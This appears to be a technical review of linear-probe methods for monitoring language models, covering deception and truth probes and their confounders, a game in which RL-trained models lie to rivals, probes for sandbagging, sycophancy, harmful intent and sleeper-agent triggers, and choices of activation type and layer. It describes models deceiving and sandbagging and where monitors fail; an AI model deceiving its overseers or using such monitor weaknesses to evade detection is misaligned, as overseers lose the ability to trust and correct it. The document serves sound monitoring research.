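| Honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest or untruthful instruction, another fitting method | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
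| Characters with a reason to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Reply to the follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

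Most earlier probes did well with the original prompts, but with a shared prompt, two of them fell from an AUROC of around 0.9 to below 0.5. One had learned from honest and dishonest instructions and the other from the follow-up question, and in both cases the system prompt or instruction in the training data revealed the label. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt hardly changed. Its dataset, DolusChat, has 129,776 replies, and its system prompts carry no information about the label. However, this probe had an AUROC of 0.032 on the compliance set, because false replies in DolusChat contradict the system prompt.

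The shared-prompt test pastes in an answer that the model would not have given under that prompt, which could itself impair a probe's performance. To check, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers under the assistant prompt instead, where one of them is again out of place. The follow-up probe's AUROC rose from 0.328 to 0.991, and the average over all the probes rose from 0.676 to 0.798. That average is slightly above the 0.778 for the original prompts, so pasted text is not the main cause of the lower scores in the shared-prompt test.

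The researchers train the new probe on plain and negated statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. They also train it on questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer. For example, the prompt says always to answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers supply both "Yes" and "No" as answers and label "Yes" as true. The models assigned more than 99% of the probability to the false answer the prompt required, so in these examples the true answer both violates the prompt and has a low probability.

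Its perfect scores on the confounder sets are unsurprising because the team designed the training data to remove those correlates. Its 0.976 on personas is more impressive because the training data contained no personas. But the added questions explain only part of the improvement. The plain-text truth probe reads the last token of the statement, and moving it to the token that ends the model's turn was enough to raise its AUROC under shared prompts from 0.607 to 0.898. Chat formatting made little difference to this score, and adding the forced wrong answers brought it to 0.975. On the compliance set, nearly all the improvement came from the forced answers, which raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000. Moving the probe to the new token had raised it only from 0.070 to 0.164.

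The results were less consistent on the other two models. On Gemma 3, the DolusChat probe had an AUROC of 0.989 on compliance and 0.934 with shared prompts, where the new probe had 0.900. So the same training data can produce a probe that tracks compliance in one model and truth in another. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder sets but only 0.171 on personas with shared prompts. Some other correlate must be responsible, but nobody has identified it yet. Only the new probe averaged at least 0.900 on personas in all three models, though it scored 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a British wizard from the world of Harry Potter. It has not been tested in long conversations, where a model may drift into a persona without being prompted to.

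### When two labels agree on every training example

An AUROC of 0.171 doesn't imply that the model is hiding the truth from the probe. Jayabahu shows why with a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 in every round so that a probe can't learn the bit from the letter.

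In conversations with allies, the true bit is always the same as the answer the model is supposed to give. Training a probe on the first label is therefore exactly the same computation as training it on the second. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so the same scores give

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu trained copies of Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning that rewarded deceiving rivals, until they lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on rivals, which by the formula means 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Another probe, trained on allies and rivals together, had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth on the same activations. The activations therefore contained the truth, but the first probe's training data had not determined whether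 it should follow the truth or the prescribed answer.

The second probe had about 700 training examples and the first about 350, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. But a linear probe can't be combining the prescribed answer with the speaker's role, because the truth is the exclusive-or of the two.

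Aliasing does not always lead to a reversal. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained only on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. Two probes can also disagree about rivals even when both have perfect accuracy on allies. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different prompts and trained a new probe for each, and their AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on one further prompt and left unchanged stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For the prompt with the largest gap, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986 on the same rounds. A researcher who saw only the 0.080 might have concluded that the prompt had made the model hide the truth.

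### Sarcasm, recital and translation

Correlates can also cause false alarms. In *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence in AI safety, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on texts they wrote to resemble deception without fooling anyone. One probe was trained on honest and dishonest instructions and the other on role-play. The probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the answers when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only" or reciting an actor's line, such as a student's excuse that a grandmother had urgent surgery.

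When the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line instead, the probes flagged less than 36%. The probes therefore don't respond to deceptive content alone. The framing of the task also seems to matter, although the wording also changed, as did the language in translation. When the model played a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of the answers and the other probe flagged only 4%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these two probes detect role-play, falsehood or deception as a topic. They note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged the last possibility.

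Whether a probe's alarm counts as false depends on how the dataset labels the answer. The medieval peasant's answers are labeled honest here because the model isn't trying to fool the user, so a perfect detector of false statements would fail this test whenever the peasant was wrong. A perfect detector of deceptive intent would fail on the persona dataset of von Klinski and colleagues, which labels the medieval physician's false answers as lies. Both tests are reasonable, but they test different claims about what a probe detects.

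### When the text gives the label away

A probe adds little if the label is obvious from the wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that detect harmful requests. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier similar to logistic regression, to distinguish requests in collections of harmful prompts from ordinary instructions and questions. Its accuracy was above 98% when the test data came from the same collections as the training data. They then tried naive Bayes on n-grams, a simple method that counts words and short word sequences without using activations. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets.

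This result shows that the datasets are too easy to reveal what the activations add, but not that the probe uses the same cues as the word counter. To test whether it does, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones and keep the grammar, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless, so they had apparently learned how harmful prompts in these collections are phrased. They also misclassified 40% to 80% of real, harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

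When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests in a different style, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. This fits the explanation, but a probe that had stopped flagging anything would also score 100% on harmless requests, so the test would need harmful requests in the new style as well. Three of the models could make the distinction themselves when asked directly whether a prompt was safe, answering correctly at least 96.5% of the time on two harmful and two harmless collections.

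*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines the same problem for a model's own behaviour, covering sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. Some of the text may reveal the behaviour, such as a system prompt instructing the model to do it or written reasoning in which the model states it. Filtering out these tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

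A monitor may legitimately use a confession in the model's reasoning, but software that reads the text can find it too. The main reason to read activations is to catch cases where the reasoning contains no confession. When the text contained no evidence of sandbagging, the probe detected it no better than chance.

Some probes are meant to give a warning before the model acts. For these probes, the situation is an additional correlate. If every dangerous situation in the data leads to a dangerous action, a probe that detects the situation will seem to predict the action. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi trained probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B at the end of unsafe text that the model could either continue or abandon. A probe could identify the prompt's subject area from these activations with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what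 the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome.

Fomin and colleagues also built a direction that separates a fine-tuned version of the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. When used as an alarm, it flagged none of the 342 examples in which Qwen continued an unsafe text. The direction had captured the difference between the two models, which was the only distinction needed to fit its training data. The sleeper-agent probes seemed much better at predicting actions, but there the trigger in the prompt determined whether a coding question would lead to vulnerable code, so detecting the situation was enough to predict the action.

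### A procedure for building the dataset

The steps below assume that the researcher has already decided what the probe should detect.

1. **List the correlates.** A checklist by Gupta and colleagues asks for two to five other explanations that would produce the same pattern. Common candidates are negation, text probability, compliance, role-play, topic, length, tone and the wording of the prompt. It helps to read a sample of the labelled examples at this stage, because labels can be wrong in systematic ways. In DeceptionBench, a published set of 150 scenarios, Gupta and colleagues found 27 in which at least one version of the prompt left out a fact the model would need to know that it was being asked to deceive. The benchmark's creators had reported 97.1% agreement with human judges.

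2. **Cross the correlates with the label.** For one yes-or-no correlate this means collecting equal numbers of examples for four combinations, such as true and false statements with and without "not". Three correlates make 16 combinations and six make 128, so it is usually practical to cross only the most worrying ones and match the two classes on the rest. Some combinations rarely occur naturally. A model seldom disobeys an instruction in order to tell the truth, for example, so von Klinski and colleagues wrote such answers themselves. Written answers may differ from on-policy text in other ways, and the test data should therefore include some text that the model produced by itself.

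3. **Split by pair or topic.** Two versions of the same statement should go into the same part of the data. A paraphrase of a training example can inflate the test score just as a duplicate can, while a negation, which has the opposite label, can push it below chance. Keeping whole topics or prompt templates out of the training data is stricter and gives a first idea of whether the probe will transfer to new domains.

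4. **Run a text-only baseline.** A classifier that counts words takes minutes to train and should use exactly the same splits as the probe. If its score is well above chance after the crossing in step 2, the remaining cues are worth looking for, and the words with the largest weights are a good place to start. For a probe that will serve as a monitor, the comparison should also include a language model that reads the same text, since that is what the probe would replace or supplement.

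5. **Test where correlate and label conflict.** Each important correlate needs its own test set, with its own AUROC, because an average over easy and conflicting examples can turn a complete reversal into a respectable 0.75. These sets can be small. Those of von Klinski and colleagues had 200 to 400 examples each. At least one should involve a correlate that played no part in designing the training data, since a probe trained to ignore compliance will naturally pass a test of compliance. If an AUROC falls well below 0.5, the next thing to check is which other label the scores follow. A new probe trained on both kinds of example can then show whether the property is still linearly decodable.

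## Choosing which type of activation to read

Once the dataset is ready, the researcher chooses which of the model's vectors the probe will read. Most studies use the residual stream without trying anything else. Recent comparisons have found types of activation that work better, sometimes by a wide margin, but their results differ on which type is best. Part of the advantage may also come from the scale of the activation values rather than from what they encode.

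### What each type contains and what it costs

The sizes below are for a model with 4,096 coordinates in its residual stream and 32 attention heads per layer.

| Activation type | Numbers per token at one layer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 4,096 | The token's embedding plus everything that attention and MLP blocks have added so far |
| Attention output | 4,096 | What this layer's attention block adds, mostly drawn from other tokens |
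| MLP output | 4,096 | What this layer's MLP block adds |
| Single attention head | 128 | What one head has gathered, before a matrix turns it into a contribution to the stream |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Often 16,000 to 1 million, nearly all zero | A re-description of one of the other vectors as a short list of active features |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild an activation from a few directions in a long list, where each direction represents one feature. Its encoder computes a number for each feature and sets nearly all of these numbers to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining number by that feature's direction and adds up the results. The sum should be close to the original activation. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept a person can name, such as mentions of living rooms. Each model and layer needs its own trained autoencoder,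 but public collections exist for a few models, such as Google's Gemma Scope for Gemma 2.

The model computes the other four types anyway, so a live monitor only has to add the probe's weighted sum. Storage is the main demand during training. At two bytes per number, the residual stream for 1,000 texts of 500 tokens takes about 4 gigabytes per layer, or 131 gigabytes for 32 layers. Also saving the attention and MLP outputs triples this. Averaging over tokens before saving cuts storage by a factor of 500 but rules out later experiments on individual tokens.

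Sparse autoencoders also need more computation. An encoder with 131,072 features does about 537 million multiplications per token, while a linear probe does 4,096. If the finished probe uses only 16 features and each feature has a fixed threshold, a monitor can compute only those 16. This doesn't work for autoencoders that keep only the largest features at each token, because the monitor must compute all the features to know which are largest.

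### Why the residual stream became the default

The residual stream is a natural first choice because it carries the outputs of earlier layers forward and is the input to later ones. It also has the same width at every layer, which makes layers easy to compare. Researchers who want to steer the model can add the probe's direction directly to the stream.

The stream is also easier to read, because common software returns it after each layer on request, whereas reading a block's output usually takes extra code to intercept the computation. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) note in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* that the stream is the typical choice both in interpretability research and when engineers extract features from a frozen model. They argue that this habit treats each layer as a single unit and ignores the vectors inside it.

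### Harmful intent in attention and MLP outputs

The strongest evidence against the default comes from monitoring. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect conversations about chemical and biological weapons in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared the residual stream with attention and MLP outputs. Each probe read one type of activation from all layers at once, joined into one long vector per token.

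He and colleagues measured performance with log-space AUROC, the area under the ROC curve when the false positive rate is on a logarithmic axis, here from 0.1% to 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, which suits a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms. They report that attention and MLP outputs beat the residual stream by 7 to 12 points on the chemical-weapons test sets, depending on the model and how the probe combined its scores across tokens. The next table gives the gains with their own pooling rule.

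| Test sets | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, MLP output | 12.0 | 6.6 | 10.9 |
| Biological, better of the two outputs | 1.5 (attention) | 3.6 (MLP) | 2.4 (attention) |

The chemical gains are large and unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard deviation of the scores for this rule was at most about 2.6 points when He and colleagues repeated training on the chemical data. The test was also fairly demanding, because the training questions were synthetic while the harmful test examples came from people trying to break Anthropic's safeguards. The gains on biology are much smaller, and the 1.5-point gain on Llama could easily be noise.

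Attention outputs do less well on the chemical sets than the overall range suggests. With the same pooling rule, MLP outputs beat attention outputs by up to 9.8 points. MLP outputs were never more than 12 points ahead of the residual stream, so on the model with the 9.8-point gap, attention outputs can have beaten the residual stream by at most 2.2 points. Replacing the residual stream with attention outputs everywhere might therefore bring little improvement.

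### Three possible reasons for the gain

The structure of a transformer helps to narrow down the explanation, though this is analysis and not an experimental result. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the residual stream after each layer, and let a and m be the attention and MLP outputs of layer ℓ. The two update equations for a layer add up to

r_ℓ − r_(ℓ−1) = a_ℓ + m_ℓ.

A probe that reads the stream at all layers can do this subtraction itself. If it gives r_ℓ the weights v and r_(ℓ−1) the weights −v, its score includes v·(a_ℓ + m_ℓ). The probe can therefore compute any weighted sum of the layers' outputs a_ℓ + m_ℓ, though it would also need the embedding to include the first layer.

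**New information.** This explanation is the least plausible. By the data processing inequality, an MLP's output cannot contain information about the text that its input lacked. Attention brings in information from other tokens, but the layer immediately adds it to the residual stream. The block outputs could still make some information easier for a linear probe to use.

**Separation.** Subtracting the stream before a layer from the stream after it gives only the sum of a and m. In the earlier two-coordinate example, a token entered a layer at (1, 0), attention added (0.2, 0.5), the MLP added (−0.2, −0.1), and the token left at (1, 0.4). The two changes to the first coordinate cancelled. A probe on the MLP output can read the −0.2, but a linear probe on the stream reads 1 for that coordinate both before and after the layer. If the MLP output varies with harmful intent and the attention output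 varies with the topic, probing the MLP output alone leaves out much of the topic information.

**Scale and regularisation.** A probe may be able to represent a good solution but still fail to learn it. Suppose a coordinate of the stream is 10 or −10 for reasons unrelated to the label, and the layer adds 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. A probe on the layer's output can read the label directly. A probe on the stream has to learn opposite weights for the values before and after the layer so that the irrelevant ±10 cancels. The variance of these two values is about 400 times as large along the direction in which they rise and fall together as along the direction in which they differ. A learning rate small enough to keep training stable along the first direction makes learning slow along the second.

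He and colleagues used the same learning rate for every probe and ended training once validation performance stopped improving. Both choices can act as regularisation, and their effect depends on the scale of the inputs. Standardising each coordinate would not solve the problem in this example, because the two values would still have a correlation of 0.995.

Training a probe on the differences r_ℓ − r_(ℓ−1) would help to tell the explanations apart. Together with the embedding, these differences contain exactly the same linear information as the stream at all layers, so any improvement over the stream would have to come from how the probe was fitted. If MLP outputs still beat the differences after careful tuning, separation would be the likely reason.

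### What comparisons at single layers add

The broader study by Odonnat and colleagues suggests that the scale of the activations matters. They probed eight points inside each layer of nine language models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. For eight of the nine models, the best point was the normalised input to the MLP block. The residual stream after a layer, the usual choice, was never the best. At 60% of the model's depth, probes on the normalised input were 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points more accurate than probes on the residual stream. Reading the residual stream at 60% depth instead of at the last layer improved accuracy by only 0.5 points on average.

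The normalised input is the residual stream after attention has added its output, divided by its own size and multiplied by a learned factor for each coordinate. It doesn't separate any block's output from the rest, so the gain probably comes from the rescaling, although reading the stream just before the MLP's addition could also contribute. Odonnat and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens in a text. Without normalisation, one token with a very long vector can dominate that average, whereas normalised tokens count about equally. A probe that scores each token separately may not show the same gain.

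Images provide a check from another domain. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed the same eight points in an image transformer with 86 million parameters. Even at its best layer, the MLP output gave the lowest accuracy of the eight on 8 of 11 datasets. The hidden vector inside the MLP, after the nonlinear function and before the second matrix, gave the highest accuracy on seven. On motion-blurred pictures, accuracy was 71.2% for the hidden vector, 67.8% for the residual stream and 60.9% for the MLP output. On an easier dataset of pet breeds, the residual stream did better than the hidden vector, at 89.2% against 83.5%. The hidden vector was four times as long as the stream in this model, which may make classes easier to separate with a flat boundary.

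The image results conflict less with those of He and colleagues than they seem to. A single layer's MLP output contains only what that block adds, but a probe that combines the MLP outputs of all layers recovers much of what the residual stream accumulates. MLP outputs may therefore be a poor choice for probing a single layer but a good one for probing all layers together.

Attention outputs have the same weakness at single layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared them with the residual stream in BERT and several newer language models, using probes to predict a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense. In the middle layers, accuracy on the dictionary form was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 from attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 from the stream. The gap for inflection was smaller, but accuracy was still higher from the stream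 at nearly all depths. This is probably because a word's identity is already in its embedding, which the stream carries forward, while attention at that word mostly fetches information about other words. The best activation type depends on the property being probed, so a result for grammar is weak evidence about harmful intent.

### Probing one head at a time

Researchers have also used probes to choose which parts of a model to change. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, a method for making a model answer more truthfully. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) recounts that Li's team fitted a logistic regression probe to each attention head and picked the heads whose probes had the highest validation accuracy. The team used the probes mainly to locate these heads, then shifted the heads'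 outputs toward truthful answers.

With 32 layers of 32 heads, this approach produces 1,024 probes, and some will do well by luck. If every probe performed at chance, independently of the others, on 100 balanced validation examples, the best would still be expected to get about 66% right. Researchers therefore need to evaluate the best head on a fresh test set, just as they do the best layer. They could also shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search to measure how accurate the best head is by chance alone.

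Several heads may encode a property together even if a probe on each head alone scores low. A probe trained on their joined outputs can combine this information, but a linear probe still couldn't compute an exclusive-or, such as the colour of a piece in Othello-GPT.

### Sparse-autoencoder features against plain probes

Sparse-autoencoder features looked promising for probing because they offered a list of ready-made concepts to build a probe from. This should help most when there are few examples or many wrong labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or athletes who play basketball. Their main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and read only the last token of each text.

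Each feature probe used the features whose average values differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. The probe was a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero. The competing methods read the residual stream directly and included ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether feature probes would help someone who already had these plain methods. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, once with feature probes among the options and once without.

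| Condition | What they varied | Result for feature probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Balanced data, up to 1,024 examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average performance fell slightly |
| Few examples | From 2 to 1,024 examples | No average improvement |
| Unequal classes | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | Worse on average than logistic regression |
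| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with changes such as another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures | Worse on average than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one feature probe directly with logistic regression. They also repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Feature probes performed better on some datasets, but a researcher could not reliably tell in advance which ones.

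The features do make a probe easier to inspect. For a dataset labeled by whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", the eight features chosen included one for mentions of living rooms and another for scientific equipment. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank such features by relevance and removed the less relevant ones. On two of the shifted datasets, keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. However, they found that simpler methods could reveal many of the same problems in the data.

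Unsurprisingly, the features did not add accuracy, since the encoder computes them from the same residual stream that the plain probes read. The encoder also discards information that isn't needed to reconstruct the activations well, which can include the property a researcher is probing for if that property accounts for very little of the variance in the activations.

The features also did not transfer reliably to new kinds of data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. On the reading-comprehension data used to find them, the best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8, and linear probes on the residual stream reached about 0.9. At layer 31, both did well on equations with missing variables. But the best features did badly on yes-or-no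 questions, and the linear probe did badly on questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities.

Heindrich and colleagues found good features for some of the harder datasets by searching on those datasets directly. The usual search on the original data had missed these features. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original data but did no better on new data than the best single feature. A feature whose description sounds general may therefore detect only one form of the concept, and researchers have to test for this as they would with any other probe.

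### Very large values in a few coordinates

A few coordinates that are much larger than the rest can distort all of these comparisons. Such values, called massive activations, occur in many language models, mainly at certain tokens such as the first one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes how early MLP blocks write them and how they attract attention to the tokens where they occur. Their size varies greatly between models. Li and Subramani found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

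A high-variance coordinate can ruin a mean-difference probe even if it has nothing to do with the label. Suppose coordinate A has the same true average in both classes and a standard deviation of 100 in each. Coordinate B averages 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 examples per class, chance alone typically makes the measured class averages of A differ by about 14, while those of B differ by about 2. The probe's direction is (14, 2), so its score is 14A + 2B. The 2B term separates the class averages by 4, but the 14A term has a standard deviation of 1,400. The AUROC is therefore about 0.50, while B alone would give 0.92.

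Standardising fixes this. For each coordinate i, the researcher subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, both computed on the training data:

x̃_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i.

The chance difference in A now shrinks to about 0.14 and the real difference in B becomes about 1.4, so the AUROC returns to about 0.92. In the original coordinates, the new probe divides each entry of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance, which is close to linear discriminant analysis ignoring the correlations between coordinates.

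Without a penalty, logistic regression doesn't in principle need standardised activations, because it can give a large coordinate a small weight. The usual penalty on squared weights makes scale matter. For a change of one standard deviation to move the score by 1, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 needs a weight of 0.01, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 needs a weight of 10. The penalty on the second weight is a million times larger, so the probe will tend to make little use of small coordinates even when they are informative. Bajwa and Poesio therefore standardised their activations before fitting a logistic regression with a strong penalty, following the settings of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes.

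The effect can be large. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) builds a probe to find which answer to a multiple-choice question a model recognises as correct, even when the prompt tells it to answer wrongly. The probe reads the residual stream at the last token of each option and uses the average difference between correct and incorrect options as its direction. On Gemma-3, its accuracy at picking the correct option was only 0.389, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Standardising raised accuracy to 0.735, in line with the other models tested.

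Dingeto ran a control in which Gemma-3 answered honestly, and the raw probe did badly there too, with an accuracy of 0.340. This suggests that the lower number came from a problem with the measurement. A researcher who compared models without standardising or running this control might have wrongly concluded that Gemma-3 was unusually good at hiding what it knows.

Massive activations also affect sparse autoencoders. In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream lay along a single direction. An autoencoder can score well by reconstructing that direction accurately, even if it reconstructs everything else only moderately well. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. A feature probe may miss a property that lies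 mostly in that unexplained part, even though the autoencoder's reported quality is nearly perfect.

The large direction also makes individual features less reproducible. An autoencoder can write the vector (10, 0) as 10 × (1, 0), or as 6.25 × (0.8, 0.6) + 6.25 × (0.8, −0.6), where the second coordinates cancel. Many combinations work equally well, so the autoencoder's random starting point determines which one it learns. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal most harmed the model's predictions had no counterpart in a second training run of the autoencoder, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. An explanation of a probe that relies on one of these features may therefore depend on the autoencoder's random starting point.

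Delisle and Tan address this by removing the main direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. They did not set out to improve probes, so it is unclear how much a feature probe would gain. The problem was also much milder in Gemma 2, the main model in both feature-probing studies described above, so it is probably not the main reason feature probes did poorly in those studies.

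Leaving out the first token is an easier precaution, but it doesn't work in every model. It reduced the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Before comparing activation types, researchers should plot the standard deviation of every coordinate and check how much variance the largest direction explains, which takes only a few minutes.

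### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies compares all five types on the same data and layers with equally careful fitting. He and colleagues tested harmful intent but joined the activations from all layers, while the single-layer comparisons covered grammar, general text classification and images. These results therefore don't show whether MLP outputs would keep their advantage in a monitor that reads one layer. The normalised input to the MLP, which did best in Odonnat and colleagues' language experiments, and the hidden vector inside the MLP are also worth testing on harmful intent.

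There is even less evidence on which activation type to read for truth and deception. The best-known probes for these properties read the residual stream, and the persona tests that exposed their weaknesses varied the training data but not the activation type. Reading a different type might reduce a probe's reliance on role-play or compliance, or it might make these correlates even easier to detect. For sparse autoencoders, the most useful missing test would be to repeat the experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues on a model with a very dominant direction, with and without the correction.

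Until such comparisons exist, the standardised residual stream is a sensible starting point because it is simple and makes results easier to compare with earlier work. A team building a monitor should also try attention and MLP outputs joined across layers, since the possible gain is large. The learning rate and penalty need to be tuned separately for each type, and the team should use validation data to choose between the types. If MLP outputs perform best, repeating the comparison with differences between successive residual vectors takes almost no extra work, because the researcher has already stored the vectors.

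## Choosing the layer

After choosing a type of activation, a researcher has to choose which layer to read it from. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so each token has 80 residual-stream activations to choose from. Most studies train a probe at each layer and keep the best one. This often works well enough, but it can overstate the probe's accuracy and favour a layer where the probe relies on a shortcut.

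### Drawing the curve

To draw a curve of accuracy by depth, the researcher stores the activation at the same token after every layer, fits a probe to each layer's activations, and plots each probe's score on validation data. All the probes should use the same examples and split. The penalty on large weights needs separate tuning at each layer, because activations tend to grow with depth.

Probing ten or twenty layers is usually enough, since neighbouring layers give similar results. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) probed ten depths in each of three models, and *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) probed 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B. Dividing the layer number by the number of layers makes depths comparable across models, so layer 14 of 32 and layer 21 of 48 are both at about 44% of the depth.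 But papers number layers differently. Some count the embeddings as layer 0, which gives a 32-layer model 33 entries, while others use "layer 0" for the output of the first layer.

The curve also needs error bars, or readers will read meaning into small bumps. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws test examples at random with replacement, recomputes the AUROC, and repeats this many times. If several examples share a question, the bootstrap should resample whole questions. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, has about seven answers per question. Sadeghi and Becker treated these answers as independent, which they acknowledge makes their intervals too narrow. Plotting a second curve for a control task also helps, because subtracting it can change which layer looks best, as it does for ELMo.

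### What the shape of the curve means

A rise in the curve shows that a linear probe can read the property more easily. Attention may have brought the information in from another token, for example, or an MLP may have turned a nonlinear encoding into a linear one, as in the exclusive-or example. Once the information is in the residual stream, later layers carry it forward, so a plateau from layer 15 to layer 60 doesn't mean that the layers in between are processing the property.

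A fall is just as ambiguous. A later block may have removed the information or made its encoding nonlinear, or other information may be obscuring it. Suppose the two classes are centered at 1 and −1 along the probe's direction, and unrelated information adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.92. If later layers add more unrelated information along this direction and the standard deviation grows to 2, the AUROC falls to 0.76, even though the original signal is unchanged.

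The curve also can't show where the model uses the property. Sadeghi and Becker compared reading with steering at the same layers. To steer, they added the mean-difference direction to the residual stream and measured how far this shifted the model toward true answers or positive words. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Steering effects for truthfulness and sentiment are in different units, so they can be compared only within a column.

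| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

AUROC varies across layers in almost the same way for truthfulness and sentiment, but the effect of steering does not. At layer 28, AUROC was above 0.93 for both, yet steering had almost no effect on truthfulness, while its effect on sentiment was the largest in the table. Sadeghi and Becker set the steering strength separately at each layer according to how much it disturbed the model on neutral text, so effects at different layers are only roughly comparable. This is unlikely to explain why the effect on truthfulness fell from 0.455 to 0.011.

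Gilg and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a study of preferences. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, computed a preference score for each task from these choices, and trained linear probes to predict the scores. At the token that ends the user's turn, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.6 at layer 2, peaked at 0.825 at layer 32, and then declined slowly up to layer 59, the last one they tested. But steering the tokens that describe the tasks changed the model's choices mainly at layers 17 to 26, with the strongest effect at layer 23.

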